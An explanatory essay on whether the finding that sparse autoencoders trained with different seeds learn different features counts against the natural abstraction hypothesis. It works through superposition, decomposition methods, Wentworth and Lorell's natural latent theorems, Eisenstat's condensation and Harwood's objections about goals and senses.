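# Does disagreement between independently learned decompositions count against natural abstractions?

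## The question and its background

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has a limited set of useful high-level concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature", and that a wide variety of capable learners, including humans, come to use them. A learner here is any system that forms a model of its environment from data. Trained neural networks are learners whose internal activity researchers can inspect. Researchers have several tools for splitting that activity into parts, each meant to represent one concept. If different learners arrive at the same concepts, one might expect these tools to return much the same parts every time.

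Independently learned decompositions of the same model often differ. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained a sparse autoencoder twice on the same part of Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The runs used the same data and differed only in the seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices, including its starting weights. Each run produced a dictionary, a list of about 131,000 features, and only 30% of the features were common to both. This overlap is at the low end. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, features from the much smaller model GPT-2 reappeared in about 75% of repeat runs on average.

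Meanwhile, many researchers hold that networks converge. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes how internal activity becomes more alike across networks as they get larger and perform better, and treats this as a hint that they are converging on one universal representation. It is not obvious how both observations can be right, or which bears on the hypothesis.

### Activations and directions

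A neural network processes an input, such as a piece of text, through a series of layers. Each layer contains many neurons, and each neuron responds to the input with a number called its activation. The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector, which is a point in that layer's activation space. This space has one dimension per neuron. The vectors that a network assigns to its inputs at a given layer are its representation of those inputs.

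A direction in activation space can run along the axis of a single neuron, but most directions mix many neurons in fixed proportions. To form a linear combination of several directions, one multiplies each by a number and adds the results. Much work on the insides of networks rests on the idea that each concept has its own direction, and that an activation vector is a linear combination of the directions for whatever concepts are present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write this linear representation hypothesis as

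$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation vector for the input $x$, $w_j$ is the direction for concept $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ is the degree to which the input has that concept.

The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Paulo and Belrose required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 before they counted a feature as shared, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. In a space of a thousand dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance. A rule like this for deciding when two features or two whole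 representations count as the same is called a matching criterion.

### More features than dimensions

A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, showed in small trained networks how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, since reading along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours, but the interference stays low as long as only a few features are present at once.

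*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose a network represents colour in two dimensions, with red at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue at $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$, so that the three directions are 120 degrees apart. Every colour is a linear combination of these three, but some different colours have the same vector. A dark red with one third of full red lands on $(1/3, 0)$, and so does a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because equal amounts of all three primaries cancel out. The colour therefore can't be identified from the vector alone. If one assumes that at most two primaries are ever present together, the vector can only mean dark red, but salmon can no longer be represented.

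The choice between the two readings in this example depended on an outside assumption about sparsity. The example is also easier than the case of a trained network because it gives the three directions in advance. In a trained network, nobody knows the directions or even how many there are.

### Three ways to take a network apart

A decomposition is a description of a network as a set of parts. Three kinds matter for this question, and each has a different starting point.

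A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. It is a small second network which learns to rebuild the activation vectors of the first from a few features at a time. In the notation of Gerasimov and colleagues, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The second adds up the feature directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, weighted by these strengths, to give an approximation $\hat h$. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$ while a penalty or a fixed cap keeps the number of active features small. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary but don't supply a list of concepts, and as Shi and colleagues point out, the procedure doesn't reveal how many features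 the network really has. Researchers interpret each feature only after training, by looking at the inputs that activate it.

A probe tests for a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. To find out whether a model distinguishes French text from other text, a researcher collects labelled examples of both, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier on them, usually a linear one. If the classifier does well on new text, the activations carry the information, and the classifier's weights give a direction for the concept. This does not show that the model uses the information, since many properties of the input can be read linearly even from networks with random weights. Nor does a weak linear probe show that a concept is missing. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which two on-or-off features share a single dimension, one pushing the activation up and the other pushing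 it down. A linear readout can account for at most half of the variance of either feature, but a readout that also cuts off negative values recovers both almost perfectly, provided the features are rare.

Circuit analysis starts with a specific behaviour of a network. For example, GPT-2 can correctly complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to" with "Mary". To find out how, researchers disable components of the network one after another, or replace their activations with those from a different sentence, and check whether the answer changes. The circuit is the subset of components and connections that, on this evidence, carries out the computation. Unlike a dictionary, a circuit describes the steps of a computation, and two networks could in principle represent the same concepts but compute with them differently.

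### Where the hypothesis comes from

The natural abstraction hypothesis originated in a series of online posts by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he asked why networks trained only to predict or generate data should end up with anything corresponding to "tree". He answered that most facts about a tree, such as the exact position of each molecule, have no predictable effect on anything far away, because noise in between wipes out the signal. Only a short summary of the tree survives, so a learner with limited capacity does well to track that summary and drop the rest, whatever its architecture.

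A year later, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) stated the idea in general form. Wentworth's physical model is a box of bouncing balls. Chaos soon destroys all information about where each ball started, apart from the few quantities that the motion conserves, which the gas laws describe. He divided the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters at a distance fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, the convergence claim, is that a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regarded the first two as empirical and thought the third would ideally rest on theorems. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) have since proved a theorem stating when a concept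 in one learner's model must be recoverable from another's.

The natural abstraction hypothesis matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, because of the problem Wentworth calls pointing. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a person would contain everything there is to know about that person's values, but nobody could pick the values out of it and direct a system towards them. If the hypothesis holds, a capable AI will represent human concepts in a form that people can find and point to. Otherwise, it may not contain any suitable representation of them.

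The 2020 post cited as evidence neural networks in which "tree" corresponds to the activity of a single neuron, or to one direction among a few neurons. A claim about which concepts learners have was therefore tied from early on to a claim about how networks store them. This gives the case against the hypothesis some initial force, because if finding such a direction for "tree" counts in favour of natural abstractions, then finding directions that change with the random seed should count at least a little against them.

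### The argument

Set out step by step, the argument from disagreement runs:

1. If there are natural abstractions, capable learners converge on them.
2. If learners converge, decompositions of those learners agree.
3. Decompositions disagree.
4. So there is evidence against natural abstractions.

If the first two steps held without exception, the third would refute the hypothesis. Nobody defends them in that form, so the conclusion is only that disagreement is evidence against the hypothesis. The strength of that evidence depends on how often decompositions would disagree even if the hypothesis were true.

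Whether natural abstractions imply convergence depends on what the hypothesis includes. Wentworth's full version includes the convergence claim, so the implication is true by definition. If the hypothesis claims only that short summaries of the world exist, learners could still miss them because they lack data or capacity. Good prediction doesn't guarantee convergence either. Wentworth and Lorell start from a problem they trace to the philosopher Quine, that two models can make identical predictions about everything observable yet have entirely different internal structures.

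Whether convergence between learners should produce agreement between their decompositions depends on whether a decomposition faithfully lists a learner's concepts, and on the level at which the learners converge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reserves the term "strong universality" for the claim that internal representations themselves approach one shared canonical form. Learners could share concepts without meeting that standard. The experiment on Llama 3 8B is an even odder test of this inference because it involved only one learner. Paulo and Belrose retrained the dictionary and left the network alone, so no difference between learners can explain the missing 70%. They were testing whether a network has a single objective decomposition that SAEs can uncover. A negative answer could still matter for the hypothesis, but less directly, because a good tool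 should find the same concepts twice if the network contains a definite set of them.

Whether decompositions disagree depends on the criterion used to match them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes networks trained from different seeds whose features line up only after one activation space is rotated onto the other. The same pair of networks therefore supports or contradicts the third premise depending on whether the criterion allows rotation.

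If the disagreement is real by some reasonable rule, it could count against any of three things. The first is the hypothesis itself, since learners may form different abstractions. Researchers have proposed a very strong form of convergence that covers brains as well as artificial networks, and have extended it from concepts to the circuits that compute them, as in the universality hypothesis that *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) sets out. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether all systems end up with the same representational structure.

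The disagreement may also come from the tools. A network may have a definite set of concepts that an SAE recovers only in part, or in a different arrangement on each run. Consistent with this, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that don't reappear individually across seeds still fill much the same region of activation space as a group.

The last candidate is the assumption that networks store concepts as separate directions. Shi and colleagues discuss evidence that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, though they note that this interpretation remains contested. An SAE can only approximate a circle with several directions, and no single set of directions is the right one. Two dictionaries could therefore differ on the days of the week even if the network and every other learner had the same concept. Paulo and Belrose themselves mention this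 possibility. The problem would affect more than SAEs. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) observes that many methods for interpreting and controlling AI systems assume linear directions when they use linear probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the assumption holds in some settings and fails in others, and that techniques built on it have the same limits.

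## Natural latents and the proof that two learners must share them

Two people can predict coin flips equally well while thinking about coins differently. Suppose Alice and Bob are about to see two long batches of flips from a coin of unknown bias. Alice thinks of the bias as the common cause of both batches. Bob has no notion of bias and uses the first batch, flip by flip, to predict the second. If both reason correctly, they agree on the probability of every possible pair of batches, so no result can favour one way of thinking over the other. This is an instance of the problem Quine raised about scientific theories in 1975.

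Wentworth and Lorell note that people seem to overcome this problem. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the candidate meanings before hearing the word. Observations like this suggest that concepts often converge, but don't explain when they must. Wentworth and Lorell look for a condition that Alice can check in her own model and that guarantees Bob's internal variables contain her concept, however he thinks.

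### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a generative model, a probability distribution over their observations and some latent variables. Latent variables, or latents, are internal quantities that a learner never observes but uses to explain its observations. The observations come in at least two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the two batches of flips or two regions of space.

A latent $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts if they are independent given its value:

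$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\; P[X_2 \mid \Lambda].$$

The coin's bias is a mediator. If you don't know the bias, many heads in the first batch are a reason to expect many in the second, but once you know it, you learn nothing about the second batch from the first. A mediator accounts for all the dependence between the parts, though it may also contain a lot of other information.

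A latent $\Lambda'$ is redundant if each part on its own is enough to work it out. Wentworth and Lorell measure any shortfall by the conditional entropy $H(\Lambda' \mid X_i)$, the average uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after seeing $X_i$. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one fair coin flip. Exact redundancy means that this entropy is zero for every part, and approximate redundancy means that

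$$H(\Lambda' \mid X_i) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every part } X_i,$$

where $\epsilon$ is small. Their example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which one can read off any small patch of the frame. A redundant variable contains only what every part reveals, and it may omit much of what the parts have in common.

A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It is redundant because you can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas. It mediates because, once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk is almost no help in predicting the state of another some distance away.

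### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts and $\Lambda'$ is redundant over the same parts, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

The exact case has a short proof. Since $\Lambda'$ is redundant, we can compute it from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone, and the two results are always equal. Mediation makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent once the value of $\Lambda$ is fixed, so the two results must then be independent too. Results that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant, so $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same idea as a flow of information. The parts can share information only through $\Lambda$, and both contain $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda$ must contain it too.

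The result degrades gradually when the conditions hold only roughly. For two parts,

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that the parts still carry about each other given $\Lambda$, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the bound on the redundancy error.

Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Because it is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator, meaning that any other contains at least the same information. It also mediates, so it determines every redundant variable and is the largest of them. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, so the two are isomorphic and an invertible function translates between them.

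The proof requires more of Alice's latent than of Bob's, which can be any mediator and doesn't have to be natural. In the opening example, Bob's latent was the first batch of flips. He has no concept of bias, but Alice can closely estimate the bias from those flips.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Suppose her latent mediates and is guaranteed to be a function of whatever mediator Bob uses. Bob may use $X_1$ itself, which mediates because someone who already knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. Her latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob may also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ too, and these two requirements make up the redundancy condition. The converse applies only to latents that mediate, because a constant is a function of any mediator Bob might use but explains none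 of the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is very nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second batch nearly always has the same median unless the coin is close to fair.

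Averaged over all possible coins, the uncertainty about the first median after seeing the second batch is about 0.058 bits. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only for coins within about 0.03 of fair. These make up 6% of the possible coins, and the uncertainty for each is about one bit, which gives an average of roughly 0.06 bits. With a mediation error of zero, the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most $2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits of uncertainty about the median. Since only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero here, a more careful version of the proof lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

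The median is redundant but isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. The two batches share nearly four bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit. Even after learning that heads were in the majority, the first batch would still help one judge whether the second will contain 550 heads or 900.

### When there is no natural latent

An exact natural latent requires a rule for $X_1$ and a rule for $X_2$ that always give the same answer, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ must be independent given that answer. Few pairs of variables meet this standard. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) takes a fair random bit and a perfect copy of it, for which the bit is a natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy just 1% of the time, the two still share 0.955 bits of information. But every combination of values is now possible,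 so only a constant can be computed with certainty from each bit separately. The approximate theorem still works well here, because the original bit mediates exactly and the noisy copy leaves only about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it.

Two imperfectly correlated Gaussian variables, such as the readings of two noisy instruments that measure the same quantity, have no exact natural latent, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Any reading on one instrument is compatible with any reading on the other. Only a constant can therefore be computed both from the first reading alone and from the second alone, and a constant can't mediate between correlated readings. Alice can take the first reading as her latent while Bob takes the second. Both latents mediate and both models make the same predictions, but neither latent is a function of the other.

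An approximate natural latent may still exist, and its quality depends on the correlation. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives the exact trade-off between the two errors for Gaussian pairs. Here the redundancy error is the amount that one reading adds to what the other already reveals about the latent. This can't exceed the entropy that Wentworth and Lorell use, so the minimum errors below apply to their measure as well. The formulas give these values, all in bits:

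| Correlation | Information the readings share | Smallest redundancy error if the latent mediates fully | Smallest level to which both errors can be held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

At a correlation of 0.3, even the best compromise has errors more than half as large as everything the readings share. At 0.99, the errors are about 7% as large. Closely related parts of the world can therefore have a useful common summary, though never an exact one. Loosely related parts give learners almost nothing to agree on.

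The same limit applies to the coin. Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent because the first 500 rolls and the second 500 give nearly the same estimate. The 2026 analysis finds that a second run of equal length still adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. This is because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, and each halving adds half a bit. Rounding the bias makes it easier for the two runs to agree on, but the rounded value no longer explains all of the dependence between them.

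### What the two learners must already have in common

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the parts in question. In an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell showed that nearly identical predictions are not enough. In their example, a channel carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that it is broken and its output is unrelated to its input, while Bob is almost certain that it copies the input perfectly. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$. For Alice, the empty latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit, because she considers the input and output almost independent. For Bob, the whole million-bit message is natural to the same precision. Their natural latents therefore differ by a million bits, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure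 of distance between probability distributions, is only about 50 bits, roughly the evidence that 50 heads in a row provide that a coin has two heads.

It is debatable how damaging this is. One commenter on the post asked whether it is a defect at all, since a single well-chosen experiment can rightly change which concepts a scientist uses. Another doubted that two learners trained on slightly different data would differ in this way. Wentworth and Lorell found a partial repair, a different way of constructing the latents that makes Alice and Bob agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of a latent implies about the channel. They also proved a general bound for this construction, though the bound weakens as the number of parts grows.

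The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts, and whether a concept counts as natural depends on that division. For example, the bias of a die is close to natural when a thousand rolls are split into two halves. If each roll is its own part, the bias is far from redundant, because a single roll reveals very little about it.

Bob's latents must also explain all or nearly all of the dependence between the parts. Any dependence he misses adds to $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$. If he misses three bits, the theorem guarantees only that his latents leave at most three bits of uncertainty about Alice's concept, which is trivially true if her concept carries less than three bits. A learner with little data or capacity could easily miss that much.

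### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that concerns all the parts, but most models of the world contain many latents, some relevant to nearly everything and others to only a few things. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, gives conditions under which two systems of latents must agree.

In *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Each visitor asks several questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The only thing to minimize is the amount of text fetched. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, so the material on differential equations belongs in a separate notebook with both tags. If each subject had its own copy,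 the clerk would fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asked about both. If a single notebook contained everything, the clerk would fetch unneeded material for every visitor.

In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and the notebooks are latents. The latent $\Lambda_S$ contributes to the given variables in the set $S$, and the latents that contribute to a variable must together be enough to reconstruct it. The cost of answering a set of questions $Q$ is the conditioned score

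$$\chi(Q) = \sum_{S \cap Q \neq \emptyset} H(\Lambda_S \mid \Lambda_T \text{ for all } T \supsetneq S).$$

This score adds up the information in every latent fetched, excluding what the more widely tagged latents already contain. It is always at least $H(X_Q)$, the information in the answers. If it equals that minimum for every $Q$, the system is a perfect condensation.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic (cat or dog, hammer or saw). The first two words together contain three bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. If the system stores each word separately, a question about these two words takes four bits, because both entries include the topic. It takes three if the topic has its own entry, tagged for all three words. If that entry is tagged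 for only the second and third words, the total goes back up to four, because the first word then needs its own copy of the topic. A low score depends on both finding the shared concept and attaching it to the right variables.

Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same given variables correspond. For every set of variables, the latents that contribute to all of them in one condensation determine the matching latents in the other, and vice versa. A more general theorem covers imperfect condensations and allows some information to leak into neighbouring latents. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, explain that a perfect condensation requires each latent to be computable from any single variable it contributes to (the redundancy condition) and the dependences among latents to follow the pattern of their tags. They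 also show that the agreement of two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result, by putting the natural latent in the notebook with all the tags and giving each $X_i$ its own notebook.

In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, Alice's latent has to be natural, but Bob's model only has to mediate. Eisenstat's result requires both learners to organise their latents efficiently, but it covers a whole hierarchy of concepts, including those that concern only one variable. Both learners must still start from the same given variables, much as Alice and Bob had to divide the world in the same way. Demski points out that some collections of variables have no condensation that is even approximately perfect, and that Eisenstat's theory ignores how much computation is needed. He also finds its rule for fetching notebooks artificial.

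Two learners' latents can agree without matching one to one. In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat expects a one-to-one match if the latents in each system are well separated, meaning that they contribute to sufficiently different sets of variables. Otherwise, it takes a small group of latents in one system to determine each latent in the other. He illustrates this with a random walk, in which a walker repeatedly steps left or right at random. One learner could summarise the path by the walker's position near the middle of the walk, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Another could do the same with slightly different cut points. Both summaries capture the dependences in the path exactly, and a few entries from one are enough to estimate any entry in the other quite well. But no entry has an exact partner, and neither choice of cut points is the correct one.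 Comparing the summaries entry by entry would therefore show disagreement, although both learners understand the path equally well and in much the same terms.

### From the theorems to trained networks

These results support the first step of the argument from disagreement, that natural abstractions lead capable learners to converge. They give much less support to the second step, that convergence makes decompositions agree. Natural latents are unique only up to an invertible function, which can be arbitrarily complicated. One network could store temperature along a single direction, while another stored it as a position on a curve that winds through many dimensions. Each version determines the other, so they are the same latent under the theorem, but a sparse autoencoder would return very different features for the two.

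The theorem also doesn't imply that the function is easy to compute. If Bob keeps track of a whole batch of flips, he has to count them before he can estimate the bias. A network's activations could also determine a concept in a way that no linear probe can read. The mismatch between Paulo and Belrose's two dictionaries is compatible with the theorem, since any natural latent that the network's activations determine was present in both runs.

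In one setting, the theorem applies fairly directly to a network. Suppose the network predicts $X_2$ from $X_1$ as well as possible, and everything it uses passes through one layer. That layer's activations then contain all the information in $X_1$ about $X_2$, so they mediate between the two. If a natural latent exists over $X_1$ and $X_2$, those activations must determine it. Real networks only approximate the best possible predictions, and many have routes that bypass any single layer, so the guarantee is weaker for them. Even in the ideal case, the theorem doesn't specify a direction for the concept, only that the layer's activations determine it.

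Wentworth and Lorell also argue, informally, that training will often produce a representation close to the natural latent itself, with little else mixed in. A system that has to pass information through a narrow channel should favour the smallest mediator, and a system that has to cope with the loss of any one input should favour variables that every input reveals. Natural latents fit both descriptions. This claim about what optimisation tends to favour is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it.

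Eisenstat's paper on condensation likewise describes what a good system of latents looks like but gives no procedure for finding one. Kirchner scored the features that different methods extract from small language models. On artificial data with seven known yes-or-no concepts, a sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. On the opening words of children's stories, it also beat principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

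The ranking reversed when the model had to track which of 50 words had come first in a list. Each method could use only a few yes-or-no features. The autoencoder used them for single words, such as "the first word is *gym*", so each was active on only about 2% of inputs. Principal component analysis split the 50 words into a few broad groups, which together revealed more about the first word. Kirchner notes that his scores rank decomposition methods and don't test Eisenstat's central claim that two good systems of latents will agree. He suggests testing this directly by training two autoencoders with different seeds and checking whether their main concepts match as the theorem predicts, but he had not yet done so.

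## What would count as a failure of convergence

The argument from disagreement assumes that capable learners converge on natural abstractions if there are any. The theorems on natural latents give conditions under which one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's model, but they don't establish which real learners meet those conditions. Disagreement can count as a failure only if the hypothesis specifies which learners should agree, about what, and in what circumstances.

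### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis combines a claim about the world, a claim about the concepts people use, and the convergence claim. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth limits the second claim to "most human concepts".

Disagreement between two networks hardly affects the claim about the world. A gas at equilibrium has a temperature whether or not anyone has the concept, so a network's failure to represent temperature is no evidence about the gas.

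Disagreement between networks affects the claim about people only indirectly, because two networks can agree with each other and still differ from humans. For instance, image classifiers trained on photographs rely heavily on texture, while people rely mostly on shape. If two networks have incompatible concepts of the same thing, at most one can match the human concept, but the disagreement doesn't show which, if either, does.

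Only the convergence claim is directly at risk, and it has several parts. Almost any learner that deals with a spinning gear will ignore the motion of individual atoms and track a few properties, such as the gear's speed of rotation $\omega$ and temperature $T$. Different learners may track different properties from the same short list.

The list is also supposed to be roughly discrete. A learner could in principle track $\omega^\alpha T^\beta$ for any exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and these quantities form a continuous family. According to the hypothesis, learners use speed $\omega$ and temperature $T$ themselves rather than arbitrary members of this family.

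Finally, a sufficiently general learner should be able to acquire any concept on the list when it becomes relevant. Someone who has never seen snow doesn't have the concept, but will pick it up from a few examples.

The natural latent theorem doesn't imply discreteness, since it fixes a latent only up to an invertible function. If a gear's speed $\omega$ and temperature $T$ together form a natural latent, then so do $\omega T$ and $\omega/T$, because you can calculate each pair from the other. Condensation does give a reason to prefer the first pair. The gear's glow depends only on its temperature, and the motion of the next gear only on its speed, so a learner that stores the two separately needs only one of them to predict each.

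### Four excuses

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood (2024) asks when a difference between two learners' concepts would refute the natural abstraction hypothesis. He considers four ways in which learners can differ and suspects that defenders of the hypothesis would explain away all four.

Learners may have different senses. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first will form the concept "blue". This difference would not count against the natural abstractions hypothesis.

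They may also live in different environments. An inhabitant of North Sentinel Island, whose people have almost no contact with the outside world, presumably has no concept of a laptop. That would be surprising only if he moved to a city, worked as a programmer and still lacked the concept.

Constraints matter because concepts save effort. A system with unlimited memory could treat every situation separately and wouldn't need concepts. At the other extreme, a tarantula doesn't have the capacity to form the concept "Bulgaria", however much information about Bulgaria it is exposed to.

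Finally, learners may have different goals. Honeybees respond to a dance that signals the location of nectar, which is useful to them but not to most people. Humans can learn what the dance means, but Harwood argues that this isn't what "converge" suggests, because it took years of study by people who specifically wanted to understand bees.

With an exemption for each of these differences, the hypothesis applies only to learners with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. He thinks this stretches the phrase "a wide variety" and comes dangerously close to what he calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", the claim that identical learners have the same concepts.

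### The pixel game

The bee example doesn't isolate goals, because bees also have different senses and much smaller brains. To isolate them, Harwood describes a game on a 6 by 6 board of black or white pixels. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the square under it. After a million steps the player receives a score, and the board is reset at random.

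Suppose player A gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. One perfect strategy has 72 rules, two for each of the 36 pixels, because each pixel might be black or white. Another has only four rules, which refer to "top half" and "bottom half". Pressure to keep the strategy short should therefore produce these two concepts.

Player B is identical except that it gets a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. Under the same pressure, B should end up with "rim" and "inner square" instead. Harwood didn't train any such players, but a short program for B would almost certainly look like this.

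The two sets of concepts are unrelated. The top and bottom halves each have 18 squares, eight of which belong to the inner square, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help in guessing whether it is on the rim. A board that is perfect for A scores 18 out of 36 for B, the same as a random board does on average.

This shows that goals can determine concepts when everything else is equal. It is a weaker counterexample to the hypothesis, because the board has almost no structure. If each pixel is set independently, no part of the board carries information about any other part, and the only natural latent is a constant. One commenter on Harwood's post made a similar point, that the halves and the rim come from the players' goals and not from the board.

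The same commenter suggested putting both players on one board, so that each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other will do. In a simpler variant, a learner sees only finished boards, half of them left by A and half by B. Either side of a board is enough to identify the player, and once the player is known, neither side gives any more information about the other. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent, and any learner predicting one side from the other needs it, whatever its goal.

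### Which excuses Wentworth gives up

Wentworth, replying in the comments on Harwood's post, fully accepted only one of the four exemptions. He agreed that learners need mostly the same environment, so if they form different concepts in different environments, that is little evidence against the hypothesis.

Learners with different senses can still converge, but the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they do. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another commenter gave the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but learned to speak.

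The learners' constraints and goals don't have to be similar. Wentworth called a lack of convergence across different ones "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. But he added the condition that the goals and constraints must reward fairly general capabilities and the learners must acquire them. The pixel game rewards a single narrow skill, so A and B don't meet this condition.

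He expects learners with different goals, even very odd ones, to converge because reasoning both correctly and efficiently requires natural abstractions. A learner could do without them by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this might take exponentially more computation. It could also use concepts that don't fit the world, but its predictions would be worse.

Less capable learners may need only some of these concepts and can ignore the rest. Those with similar senses or goals will select similar ones. Wentworth maintains that the hypothesis still makes a nontrivial prediction about such learners, which is that they should all select from one discrete set of concepts rather than from a continuum of alternatives.

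### Caring about a single particle

Wentworth had considered the objection about goals earlier in 2024, in a discussion of gases. Pressure is a useful concept for anyone who cares about a gas's large-scale behaviour, but it seems useless to someone who cares only where one particle will be.

He answered that pressure, volume and temperature remain the right summary even then. Because of chaos, nobody without extremely precise measurements can predict the particle's later position any better than these three quantities allow. People can choose what to care about, but physics and the precision of their instruments limit what they can predict. If their goal concerns something entirely unpredictable, such as a distant decimal place of the particle's position, no concept helps.

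This answer makes the summary depend on what the observer can measure. Wentworth accepted that learners with different senses could have different natural summaries, and that goals might influence which summaries they track. He expects these differences to shrink as learners become more general. People can't see heat, for example, but they can build thermal cameras and then think about temperature patterns almost as easily as about colours.

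Some goals encourage this kind of generality. In a game that reveals its winning condition only near the end, a good player has to gather information and resources that would be useful under many possible conditions. A learner in that position benefits from having many concepts and being able to learn new ones quickly. Wentworth believes that humans have this ability and that the AI systems most important for safety will too.

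This version of the hypothesis is about which concepts a learner could acquire, which is harder to check than which ones it already has. A dictionary trained on a network's activations can, at best, list the concepts the network uses on the inputs it was given. If a concept is missing from that list, the network might still be able to learn it from a few examples.

### One set of concepts or several useful ones

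Versions of the natural abstraction hypothesis also differ on how closely equally capable learners must agree. Under the strict version, the unique abstraction hypothesis, each part of the world has one definitive set of concepts, which humans and AI systems should both arrive at. The looser useful abstraction hypothesis allows several good ways of describing the same thing, as long as there are few enough that an AI system has a good chance of learning the human ones too.

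Navigators in different cultures have used different methods to find their way at sea. This counts against a unique set of navigational concepts, but not against a small set of useful ones from which each culture chose according to its tools and knowledge. The two readings could both be right if there is one complete summary of everything predictable about a system, and each learner captures only the parts relevant to its senses and goals.

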